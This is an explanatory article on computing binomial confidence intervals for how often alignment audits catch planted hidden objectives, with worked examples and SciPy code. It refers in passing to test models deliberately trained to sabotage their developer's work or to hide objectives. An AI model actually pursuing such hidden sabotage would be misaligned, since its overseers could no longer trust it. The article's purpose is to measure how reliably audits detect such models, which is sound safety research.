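# Confidence intervals for the detection rate of AI audits: exact binomial methods and the rule of three

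## What a detection rate measures and what a confidence interval says about it

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended objectives and behaviours. The auditor can be a person, a team, or another AI system with tools for questioning the model and inspecting its internal activations. Some developers run these audits before they release a model. Anthropic has cited its pre-deployment audits of its Claude models as evidence that the models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the audits would catch a real problem. Auditors can't measure this on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them have a problem.

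Researchers therefore build test cases by training a model to have a known hidden objective or behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism, or planted model. An auditor who does not know what was planted investigates the model, and the researchers score the auditor's answer against the truth. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that this practice assumes that planted models represent deployed models well enough for the findings to carry over. Researchers cannot check that assumption from the scores alone.

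The scores are often small counts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. That game had only one planted model, so its count is evidence about how often a team finds that one objective. If an audit method instead catches three of four different planted models, how good is the method?

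### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any such count needs a hit rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the auditor's answer counts as finding the planted problem. A planted model whose problem the audit fails to identify is a miss. In AuditBench, a collection of 56 planted models with 14 hidden behaviours, an AI investigator finishes by writing ten predictions, and a second language model decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. A rule that considered only one of the ten predictions could never give more hits and would probably give fewer.

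A false alarm occurs when an audit reports a hidden problem in a clean model. Researchers can count false alarms only if they include clean models in the test. The count matters because an auditor who called every model a saboteur would never miss one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, identified all five correctly, with no misses and no false alarms. The auditor put some probability, though less than 50 percent, on sabotage in the benign models, so a low enough cut-off would have produced false alarms.

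The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the probability that an audit catches the planted problem in a model drawn from a stated population of models that have one. The rate depends on who or what performs the audit. In the sabotage test, the agent alone found one of the three saboteurs, and its detection rate is separate from that of a human working with the agent, even though both audits covered the same models. The rate also depends on the population, so it is hard to interpret if the population isn't given. Using ordinary chat alone, the AuditBench investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a planted habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64.

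The observed share of hits, 3/4 or 75 percent, is an estimate of the detection rate. The rate itself stays unknown.

### The binomial model

To get from the count to the rate, one needs a model of how the count arises. Write n for the number of planted models, k for the number of hits and p for the detection rate. The binomial model gives the chance of exactly k hits as

P(k hits) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

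The bracket counts the orders in which k hits and n − k misses can occur, and the remaining factors give the probability of any one such order. For 3 hits in 4, the miss can fall on any of the four models, so the probability is 4p³(1 − p). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) starts from the same statistical model for ordinary AI benchmarks, treating each question as a Bernoulli trial, which has two outcomes and some underlying probability of success.

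The formula holds under three assumptions.

- **A fixed n.** The researchers settle the number of planted models before they start. Suppose they instead keep adding models until they have three hits. They can still end on 3 of 4, but now the last model has to be a hit, the miss has only three places to fall, and the chance becomes 3p³(1 − p). Researchers who stop whenever the running score looks good will report flattering scores more often than the binomial formula allows.
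- **A common probability of a hit.** Every trial has the same p. Planted models clearly differ in difficulty, as the AuditBench figures show, but that alone does no harm. If the researchers draw each model at random from the population, each has the same chance of being a hit before the draw, namely the population average. The trouble comes when they hand-pick the set.
- **Independent trials.** Once p is given, the outcome on one model carries no information about the outcome on another. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each of 56 models, which makes 896 outcomes for each set of tools, but n is not 896 if runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

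### What 3 of 4 can tell apart

Putting different true rates into 4p³(1 − p) shows how little the result discriminates between them.

| True detection rate | Chance of exactly 3 hits in 4 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

An audit that detects 90 percent of problems would produce this result 29 percent of the time, and an audit that detects 50 percent would produce it 25 percent of the time. Statisticians call these figures the likelihoods of the different rates. Likelihoods let us compare the rates, but they are not the probabilities that the rates are true. They need not add up to 100 percent, because each row assumes a different detection rate. The result favours 90 percent over 50 percent by a factor of about 1.2, which is very weak evidence.

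Catching 3 of 4 is weak evidence about the true detection rate because the sample is so small. That result is only 1.4 times as likely under a true rate of 75 percent as under one of 90 percent. If the same audit had caught 30 of 40, the observed rate would still be 75 percent, but the result would be about 40 times as likely under the lower true rate as under the higher one.

A binomial confidence interval is worth reporting even for a sample as small as four trials. The binomial model is as valid for four trials as for four hundred, and the width of the interval shows how uncertain the detection rate is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for AI evaluation that reports no statistics below 15 items, a cutoff Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by simulation. That is a reasonable default for a general tool, which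 has to handle comparisons and graded scores as well as simple counts, but it is too strict for a single count of hits. Arawjo also notes that only 16 percent of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Without them, readers may take a bare "75 percent" at face value.

### Confidence level and coverage

A confidence interval is a range of values for the unknown rate, computed from the data by a fixed procedure. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1934. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition, which is that over repeated sampling, the procedure has a fixed probability of producing an interval that contains the true value, whatever that value is.

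Suppose the true detection rate is 90 percent and researchers run the same study thousands of times, each time with four fresh planted models. About 66 percent of the studies end with 4 hits, 29 percent with 3, 5 percent with 2, and very few with 1 or 0. The procedure assigns one interval to each count from 0 to 4, so it can produce only five intervals. The true rate stays at 90 percent while the interval varies from study to study, and only some of the intervals contain 90 percent.

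The confidence level is the share of studies in which the interval should contain the true rate, usually 95 percent. Coverage is the share in which it actually does, and the two can differ widely. A common textbook interval takes the share of hits plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error estimates how much that share varies from one study to the next. After 4 hits in 4 trials, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 100 percent and excludes the true rate of 90 percent. Only studies with 2 or 3 hits produce intervals that contain the true rate, so the nominal 95 percent interval has a coverage of 34 percent. Coverage improves slowly as samples grow. In simulations with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that the same kind of interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time at 100 trials.

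The 95 percent describes how often, before any data are collected, the procedure can be expected to produce an interval that contains the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate lies inside the one interval a study has produced. Neyman considered whether it could be read that way, and Morey and colleagues quote his answer, which "is obviously in the negative". They illustrate the point with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is the larger, the procedure reports all numbers from minus to plus infinity, and otherwise it reports an empty interval. Half of its intervals contain the true average, so it is a valid 50 percent procedure, yet anyone who sees one of those intervals knows for certain whether it contains the true average.

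The error is harder to see with serious procedures, which may be why the misreading survives. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. It found that the misreading was common and that experience did not reliably correct it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such errors, stresses that even the long-run 95 percent holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct. For an audit trial, those include the three assumptions of the binomial model.

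### Credible intervals

A Bayesian credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, contains the rate with a stated probability, given the data and a prior distribution. The prior describes how probable each rate was before the data came in. The choice of prior affects the interval, and with four trials the effect is large.

A flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable, gives a 10 percent probability to a detection rate of 90 percent or more. After 3 hits in 4, that probability falls to 8 percent. Someone more optimistic might start from a prior that averages 90 percent and weighs as much as ten earlier trials (a Beta(9, 1) distribution), and the same result would lower their probability from 61 percent to 38 percent. The difference between 8 and 38 percent comes entirely from the priors, and four planted models are too few to bring the two estimates close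 together.

### When a claim of 90 percent is supported

The usual two-sided 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent chance that the whole interval lies above the true rate and a 2.5 percent chance that it lies below. But a claim about an audit is normally one-sided, for example that the method catches *at least* 90 percent of planted problems. The guide to misinterpretations recommends a one-sided test for a similar medical question, whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one.

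The matching one-sided interval runs from a lower confidence bound up to 100 percent and puts the whole 5 percent allowance for error on the lower side. For the same data, the 95 percent lower bound is therefore somewhat higher than the lower end of a two-sided 95 percent interval. It equals the lower end of a two-sided 90 percent interval, so readers need to know whether a published lower limit comes from a one-sided or a two-sided interval.

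A claim of 90 percent sensitivity is supported when the 95 percent lower confidence bound is at or above 90 percent. If the bound's actual coverage is at least 95 percent, an audit whose true rate is below 90 percent will meet this standard in at most 5 percent of studies. For the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound, an equivalent check uses the binomial formula to calculate how often an audit with a true rate of exactly 90 percent would do at least as well as the observed result. The claim is supported if that probability is 5 percent or less. The probability is 95 percent for 3 hits in 4 and 66 percent for 4 in 4, so no result from four planted models can support the claim. This does not show that the claim is false, because four models are too few to establish it even if it is true.

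People often substitute a much weaker statement for this one, saying that 90 percent lies inside the interval or that the data are "consistent with" 90 percent. Morey and colleagues cite the philosophers of statistics Deborah Mayo and Aris Spanos, who call it a "fallacy of acceptance" to treat a value as warranted merely because the interval contains it. After 3 hits in 4, the exact two-sided 95 percent interval contains both 50 and 90 percent. It still contains 90 percent after 2 hits in 4. An audit with a true rate of 90 percent would miss two or more of four planted models about 5.2 percent of the time, and the interval excludes a rate above the observed one only when the probability of a result that low is under 2.5 percent. An audit with a true detection rate of 50 percent would score 2 or more out of 4 in 69 percent of studies, and its developers could truthfully describe each of those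 results as consistent with a detection rate of 90 percent.

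## Computing the interval when 3 of 4 planted models are caught

Several methods can compute a 95 percent interval for the detection rate, and for 3 hits in 4 their lower limits differ by more than ten percentage points. Each method uses only the number of hits k, the number of planted models n and the confidence level, so the steps below work for any other count. All rely on the three assumptions of the binomial model.

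Most of these procedures invert a test. For each candidate value of the true detection rate, they test whether 3 hits in 4 would be a surprising result if that value were correct. The confidence interval is the set of values for which the result would not be surprising. The procedures differ in how they measure surprise.

### The textbook interval

The textbook formula, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

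p̂ ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of hits, k/n. For a two-sided 95 percent interval, z is 1.96, because a standard normal variable has a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding 1.96. The calculation for 3 of 4 follows.

- The observed share is 0.75.
- The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 4) = 0.2165.
- The margin is 1.96 × 0.2165 = 0.424.
- The interval is 0.75 ± 0.424, or 33 to 117 percent.

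The normal-approximation interval for 3 of 4 has an impossible upper limit of 117 percent. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the interval extends below 0 or above 100 percent whenever the share of hits or the share of misses is below 1/(1 + n/z²). With four models that threshold is 49 percent, so 2 of 4 is the only result whose interval has nonzero width and stays between 0 and 100 percent.

If exactly one planted model is missed, the upper end of the interval is above 100 percent however many models the researchers test. For 99 hits in 100, it is about 101 percent. With no misses, as in the earlier example of 4 hits in 4, the interval shrinks to a single point. A good audit method misses few models, so the formula tends to fail for the methods people most want to make claims about. Bowyer and colleagues saw both failures when they put error bars on a 20-question tool-use benchmark.

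Textbooks usually attach a warning to the formula. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, collected the warnings from 11 popular texts, and a typical one requires at least five hits and five misses. A result of 3 of 4 has too few of both. An audit that catches 90 percent of planted models would need a trial of about 50 to produce five misses. Brown and colleagues found that the interval's coverage can be poor even when results meet such requirements, and they concluded that nobody should use it.

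### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, observed that a single estimate is "of little use unless associated with a measure of its reliability". They considered a random sample of n units from a very large population in which an unknown proportion has some characteristic. In an audit trial, the units are planted models and the characteristic is being caught by the audit. They wanted a rule that gives a lower and an upper limit for the unknown proportion, for every n and every count of units with the characteristic.

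Their interval takes its probabilities straight from the binomial formula, with no normal curve. The lower end is the rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For 3 of 4, "as good or better" means 3 or 4 hits:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 4p³ − 3p⁴ = 0.025

The left side rises steadily as p goes from 0 to 1, so trial and error finds the solution quickly. A rate of 0.20 gives 0.0272, which is too high, and 0.19 gives 0.0235, which is too low. A rate of 0.194 gives 0.02496 and 0.195 gives 0.0253, so the lower end is 19.4 percent.

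The upper end is the rate at which a result as poor as the observed one, or poorer, would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The only result better than 3 hits is 4 hits, which has probability p⁴, so the equation is

1 − p⁴ = 0.025

This gives p = 0.975^(1/4) = 0.994. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 19.4 to 99.4 percent. It extends 56 percentage points below the observed 75 percent and 24 above it, which is reasonable because 75 percent is much farther from 0 than from 100.

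The lower and upper ends come from separate calculations. As Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explain, each end of such an interval is also a one-sided bound, here at the 97.5 percent level. To get the one-sided 95 percent lower bound, which decides whether a claim of "at least 90 percent" is supported, replace 0.025 with 0.05 in the first equation:

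4p³ − 3p⁴ = 0.05

The solution is 24.9 percent. After catching 3 of 4 planted models, researchers can claim by this standard only that their audit detects at least about a quarter of such problems.

For larger trials the tail sums have many terms, and it is easier to use a Beta distribution. This is a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. The ends of the interval are

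lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

where the 2.5% quantile is the value with 2.5 percent of the distribution below it. The link to the binomial is easier to see with random numbers. Suppose a computer draws n random numbers between 0 and 1 and scores a hit for each one below p. The number of hits then follows the binomial formula. There are at least k hits exactly when the kth smallest number is below p, and the kth smallest of n such numbers has a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Finding the p at which "at least k hits" has a probability of 2.5 percent is therefore the same as finding that distribution's 2.5% quantile.

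For 3 of 4, the two distributions are Beta(3, 2) and Beta(4, 1). In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 2) returns the lower limit, 0.194, and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 1) returns the upper limit, 0.994. A Beta distribution cannot have a zero parameter, so the upper formula fails if the audit catches every model, and the lower formula fails if it catches none. The upper limit is then 100 percent in the first case, and the lower limit is 0 in the second. Clopper and Pearson supplied charts in 1934 for reading off the limits and planning sample sizes, because software could not yet compute the quantiles.

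### The Wilson interval

Brown and colleagues trace the Wilson interval to Wilson (1927), *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. Like the textbook formula, it uses the normal curve, but with a different standard error.

The Wald interval computes one standard error from the observed share of 75 percent and applies it to every candidate rate. But if the true rate were 95 percent, results would vary from study to study as they do for a 95 percent audit, which is much less than for a 75 percent audit. The score test, which the Wilson interval inverts, uses the standard error that belongs to the candidate rate p:

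(p̂ − p) / √( p(1 − p) / n )

The interval keeps every p for which this ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96. At the two ends the ratio is exactly 1.96 or −1.96, so squaring both sides gives

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / n

For 3 of 4, z²/n is 3.8415/4 = 0.9604. Multiplying out and collecting terms turns the condition into a quadratic equation:

1.9604p² − 2.4604p + 0.5625 = 0

Its solutions are 0.301 and 0.954, so the 95 percent Wilson interval is 30.1 to 95.4 percent. Solving the quadratic once for all k and n gives a closed formula:

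[ k + z²/2 ± z × √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

With k = 3 and n = 4, this becomes (4.92 ± 1.96 × 1.308) / 7.84, which gives the same two ends, 30.1 and 95.4 percent. The standard error is 22.9 points at the lower end and 10.4 points at the upper end. Each end is 1.96 of its own standard errors from 75 percent, so the interval extends further below 75 percent than above it, and it always stays between 0 and 100 percent. For a one-sided 95 percent lower bound, the same formula with z = 1.645 and the minus sign gives 35.6 percent.

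The middle of the Wilson interval is 62.8 percent, well below the observed 75 percent. In a comment published with the paper by Brown and colleagues, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull explain that the midpoint is the share of hits after adding z², or about 3.84, imaginary trials to the data, half of them hits and half misses. These count almost as much as the four real trials here, but would hardly matter if 400 models were tested.

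Agresti and Coull turned this idea into a shortcut that needs only a pocket calculator. They add two hits and two misses to the count, then apply the textbook formula. For 3 of 4, that means 5 hits in 8 and an interval of 29 to 96 percent, close to the Wilson interval. The upper limit can still exceed 100 percent when there are no misses.

The Wilson interval is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval because it relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for four trials. At the Wilson interval's lower end, a true detection rate of 30.1 percent, the exact binomial probability of catching 3 or more models is 8.4 percent. At its upper end, 95.4 percent, the probability of catching 3 or fewer is 17 percent. The normal approximation treats both probabilities as 2.5 percent. The Clopper-Pearson method moves each end outward until the exact probability is 2.5 percent.

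### The Jeffreys interval

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian credible interval. It spans the middle 95 percent of the posterior distribution, which is the prior updated with the data.

Beta distributions make convenient priors here, because updating them takes only addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after k hits and n − k misses the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The two prior parameters therefore act like hits and misses from an earlier trial. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which amounts to half a hit and half a miss. Its density is proportional to

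p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

This curve is U-shaped, so the prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent than to rates in the middle. The likelihood of 3 hits in 4 is proportional to p³(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

p^(5/2) × (1 − p)^(1/2)

which is the shape of a Beta(3.5, 1.5) distribution. Its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are 0.284 and 0.972, so the 95 percent Jeffreys interval is 28.4 to 97.2 percent. The 5% quantile, 34.9 percent, is the one-sided lower bound.

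These quantiles have no simple formula. Brown and colleagues give a table of the limits for 7 to 30 trials and an approximation that needs only the value of z. Their table doesn't cover 3 of 4, but the approximation is within one percentage point of each limit in that case.

For the lower limit, Clopper-Pearson uses Beta(3, 2) and Jeffreys uses Beta(3.5, 1.5), which is what the Clopper-Pearson formula would give for 3.5 hits in 4. The Jeffreys upper limit equals the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 2.5 hits in 4. The Jeffreys interval therefore always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues use this relation between the formulas to justify the Jeffreys interval to readers who do not accept its prior.

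The formula needs an exception when the audit catches every planted model. With 4 of 4 caught, the posterior is Beta(4.5, 0.5), whose 97.5% quantile is 99.99 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, none of the five intervals a four-model trial can produce would contain it, so coverage would be zero. Brown and colleagues therefore set the upper end to 100 percent when the audit catches every model and the lower end to 0 when it catches none.

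The modified Jeffreys interval sets the upper end to 100 percent after a single miss as well as after none, so catching 3 of 4 gives an interval of 28.4 to 100 percent. Anyone who reports a Jeffreys interval for a trial with one miss should say which version it is.

### The probability that the rate is 90 percent or more

Under a flat prior, as noted earlier, 3 hits in 4 leave an 8 percent probability that the audit detects at least 90 percent of problems. The same addition rule produces that figure. The flat prior, also called the uniform prior, is Beta(1, 1), so the posterior is Beta(1 + hits, 1 + misses), the form that Bowyer and colleagues use. For 3 of 4 that is Beta(4, 2), and the probability that the rate lies below some value x is

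5x⁴ − 4x⁵

At x = 0.9 the formula gives 0.919, which leaves the 8 percent chance that the detection rate is above 90 percent. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.1875, so there is a 19 percent chance that the audit misses more problems than it catches. The middle 95 percent of this posterior runs from 28.4 to 94.7 percent.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is Beta(3.5, 1.5), and the probability of a rate of 90 percent or more is 15 percent, nearly twice as high as under the uniform prior. Most of this gap was there before any data arrived, because the Jeffreys prior puts a 20 percent probability on such rates, twice as much as the uniform prior does, even though people often describe both priors as uninformative.

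### The intervals side by side

The table gives the results for 3 of 4 models caught and, for comparison, the two-sided intervals for 15 of 20, the same detection rate in a larger trial. All figures are percentages at the 95 percent confidence level.

| Method | 3 of 4, two-sided | 3 of 4, one-sided lower bound | 15 of 20, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 32.6 to 117.4 | 39.4 | 56.0 to 94.0 |
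| Clopper-Pearson | 19.4 to 99.4 | 24.9 | 50.9 to 91.3 |
| Wilson | 30.1 to 95.4 | 35.6 | 53.1 to 88.8 |
| Jeffreys | 28.4 to 97.2 | 34.9 | 53.6 to 89.8 |

The table in Brown and colleagues lists only counts up to about half of n, so the Jeffreys interval for 15 of 20 has to be worked out from the entry for 5 of 20. That entry is 10.2 to 46.4 percent, and subtracting both limits from 100 gives 53.6 to 89.8 percent. This works because 15 hits in 20 means 5 misses, and the detection rate is 100 percent minus the miss rate. Garthwaite and colleagues list this symmetry among the properties that any sensible method should have. Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals have it too.

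With four models, the lower bound varies by almost 11 points across the Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys methods. With 20 models, the three methods agree to within 3 points at either end. Which one to prefer depends on how much a shortfall in coverage matters. With 3 of 4 caught, however, even the Wilson lower bound, the highest of the three, is only 35.6 percent, so none of the methods supports a claim that the audit catches at least half of the planted problems.

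### Software calls

SciPy, a free Python library for scientific computing, computes all of these figures except the Wald interval in a few lines of code. The comments show the output, rounded to three decimals.

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

result = binomtest(k=3, n=4)
result.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")    # Clopper-Pearson: 0.194, 0.994
result.proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")   # Wilson: 0.301, 0.954
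beta(3.5, 1.5).interval(0.95)                 # Jeffreys: 0.284, 0.972

# One-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound: 0.249, 1.0
binomtest(k=3, n=4, alternative="greater").proportion_ci(0.95)

# Chance of 3 or more hits in 4 if the true rate is 90 percent: 0.948
binomtest(k=3, n=4, p=0.9, alternative="greater").pvalue

# Probability of a rate of 90 percent or more, uniform prior: 0.081
beta(4, 2).sf(0.9)
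```

If an audit catches k of n planted models, the *binomtest* calls take k and n in place of 3 and 4. The Jeffreys call takes k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5, and the last line takes k + 1 and n − k + 1.

SciPy has included the function *binomtest* since version 1.7.0. Its argument p is the rate under test and affects only the p-value, so leaving it at the default of 0.5 does not change the interval. SciPy finds the Clopper-Pearson limits by solving the two tail equations with a root-finding routine, which automates the trial and error done by hand above.

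The setting `alternative="greater"` replaces the two-sided interval with a lower bound and fixes the upper end at 1. SciPy's documentation gives the example of a car maker who claims that at most 10 percent of its cars are unsafe. Inspectors find 3 unsafe cars in 15, or 20 percent, but the lower bound is 5.7 percent. This is below the claimed 10 percent, so the inspection does not refute the claim.

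The software can return an unexpected interval in two cases. SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* also accepts the method "wilsoncc", a Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which adjusts for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. For 3 of 4 it returns 21.9 to 98.7 percent, much closer to Clopper-Pearson than to the ordinary Wilson interval. The Jeffreys call does not include the exception for a trial without misses, so after 4 of 4, `beta(4.5, 0.5).interval(0.95)` returns an upper end of 0.9999, which the user has to replace with 1.

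Another Python function, statsmodels' *proportion_confint*, offers all four intervals through one argument. The method "beta" gives Clopper-Pearson, and "wilson" and "jeffreys" give the intervals of those names. The default is the Wald interval, cut off at 0 and 100 percent. For 3 of 4, the default output is 32.6 to 100 percent, which looks plausible because the cutoff hides the warning sign of an upper limit above 100 percent. For 4 of 4, the default output is 100 to 100 percent.

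## Choosing between Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys

Statisticians disagree about which interval to use because they disagree about what "95 percent" should mean. Some want coverage of at least 95 percent whatever the true rate is, and the Clopper-Pearson interval meets that standard. Others want coverage that averages about 95 percent over all possible true rates, and they accept lower coverage at some rates to get a shorter interval. They usually recommend Wilson or Jeffreys. In an audit trial, the stricter standard can raise the number of planted models needed by more than half.

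### Why coverage oscillates

With four planted models, the one-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson lower bound can take only five values: 0, 1.3, 9.8, 24.9 and 47.3 percent for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hits respectively. The bound is wrong when it exceeds the true detection rate, and how often that happens depends on where the true rate falls among these values.

If the true rate is 60 percent, all five values lie below it, so the bound is right in every study and coverage is 100 percent. At a true rate of 47 percent, a study that catches all four models gives a bound that is slightly too high. That happens in 0.47⁴, or 4.9 percent, of studies, so coverage is 95.1 percent. At 30 percent, catching all four is still the only result that gives a wrong bound, but it happens in less than 1 percent of studies, so coverage is above 99 percent. Just below 24.9 percent, catching three models also gives a bound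 that is too high, and coverage drops back to 95 percent.

A plot of coverage against the true rate has a sawtooth shape. Garthwaite and colleagues note that every method of forming binomial intervals produces this pattern, because hits come in whole numbers. For a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, coverage is 95 percent at its lowest points and higher everywhere else, so statisticians call the method conservative. With Wilson and Jeffreys, coverage is above 95 percent at some true rates and below it at others.

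Garthwaite and colleagues also averaged the coverage of one-sided 95 percent bounds over the true rates, leaving out the range in which a bound cannot be wrong. With 20 trials, the average was 97.1 percent for Clopper-Pearson, 94.7 percent for Wilson and 94.6 percent for Jeffreys. Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, measured how conservative the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is by finding the nominal level at which it would cover the true rate 95 percent of the time on average. A nominal 90 percent interval was enough with 20 trials, and a nominal 82 percent interval was enough with five.

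### The case for average coverage

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull argued in 1998 that approximate intervals are better than exact ones. They called it "inappropriate to treat [the Clopper-Pearson] approach as optimal for statistical practice" (quoted in Garthwaite and colleagues). In 2001, Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples, and Agresti and Coull's shortcut of adding two hits and two misses for larger ones.

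The practical objection to Clopper-Pearson is that its intervals are needlessly wide. Cameron (2010), in *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy*, argues that such intervals lead scientists to put too little confidence in their results, and so to waste the resources they spent on the data. This matters for audit researchers too, because they have to train and audit every extra planted model. Cameron also defends judging a method by its average coverage, since anyone who considers all true rates equally probable beforehand should at least want a method with the right coverage when averaged over those rates.

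A different argument comes from particle physics, where researchers often plot many detection efficiencies, each with its own interval, on one chart. Dembinski and Schmelling (2021), in *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments*, point out that readers judge such a chart as a whole. If a theoretical curve is right, about 68 percent of the 68 percent intervals should touch it. Clopper-Pearson intervals would touch it too often, so a poor theory could look better than it is. Dembinski and Schmelling therefore prefer the Wilson interval. The same reasoning applies to a chart of detection rates for a dozen auditing tools.

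Bowyer and colleagues compared interval methods for AI evaluation in a simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 evaluations of each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, using 100 confidence levels between 80 and 99.5 percent. The textbook (Wald) interval contained it less often than intended, as did the bootstrap interval, which is built by resampling the observed results. Only the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the intended coverage in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using one of those two and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide.

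Bowyer and colleagues' result for the Bayesian interval is less informative than it looks, because a 95 percent credible interval must contain the true rate 95 percent of the time when the true rates come from the same distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Their additional simulations, in which the prior did not match, are better evidence. In one, the true rates clustered around 83 percent, and the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples. This is the safer kind of error, and it faded as the samples grew. They found much the same behaviour when they fixed the true rate at 50, 80 and 95 percent. All of these simulations used two-sided intervals, whereas a claim of 90 percent is decided by a one-sided bound.

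### What exactness costs, and what it buys

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, showed that a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees coverage, is on average about 1/n wider than a Jeffreys interval. The difference hardly depends on the true rate or the confidence level. With 20 planted models, it is about 5 percentage points. The intervals for 15 of 20 in the previous section differ in width by about 4 points.

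Thulin also calculated how many more trials Clopper-Pearson needs to match the width of the Jeffreys interval. Suppose researchers expect a detection rate near 90 percent and want a two-sided 95 percent interval. For an interval about 20 points wide, his formulas give about 44 planted models for Clopper-Pearson and 35 for Jeffreys, so guaranteed coverage requires about a quarter more models. For an interval 5 points wide, Jeffreys needs about 550 models and Clopper-Pearson needs about 40 more, an increase of about 7 percent.

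He also examined how far the coverage of the approximate intervals can fall. With 250 trials and true rates between 1 and 99 percent, the lowest coverage was about 88 percent for Jeffreys and 93 percent for Wilson. Even with 2,000 trials, neither method's lowest coverage was above 94 percent, so a larger sample does not quickly remove the problem.

Coverage is usually worst when the true rate is near 0 or 100 percent. Defenders of average coverage argue that few people are interested in rates that extreme, and Thulin accepts that the range from 10 to 90 percent may be more relevant for many studies. This argument does not apply to audits, because a good audit has a detection rate near 100 percent.

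Another reason to take exact methods seriously, according to Thulin, is that a count of successes often follows the binomial distribution exactly. In much of statistics the model is only an approximation, so an exact guarantee would mean little. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for an audit only if its trials meet the three assumptions of the binomial model.

Thulin raised the nominal confidence level of the shorter Jeffreys interval until its lowest coverage reached 95 percent, and found that the adjusted interval was worse than Clopper-Pearson. In his example, with a true rate of 50 percent and a target width of 4 points, Clopper-Pearson needed 186 fewer observations than the adjusted Jeffreys interval.

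### Testing the methods on a claim of 90 percent

Suppose researchers want to claim that their audit catches at least 90 percent of planted problems, and they plan a trial in which it must catch the problem in every model. They need the smallest n at which the one-sided 95 percent lower bound for n detections in n models reaches 90 percent, and this n depends heavily on the interval method.

An audit with a true detection rate of exactly 90 percent catches all n models with probability 0.9ⁿ, which gives how often it would pass each test. The last column of the table gives the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the same perfect score.

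| Lower bound used | Models needed, all caught | Chance that a 90% audit passes | Clopper-Pearson bound for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 18 | 15.0% | 84.7% |
| Wilson | 25 | 7.2% | 88.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 28 | 5.2% | 89.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 29 | 4.7% | 90.2% |

An audit with a detection rate of exactly 90 percent satisfies the claim. One at 89.9 percent does not, but it would pass the Jeffreys test 14.7 percent of the time, almost three times the 5 percent a reader would expect from a 95 percent bound. By the Clopper-Pearson standard, catching 18 of 18 supports a claim of about 85 percent.

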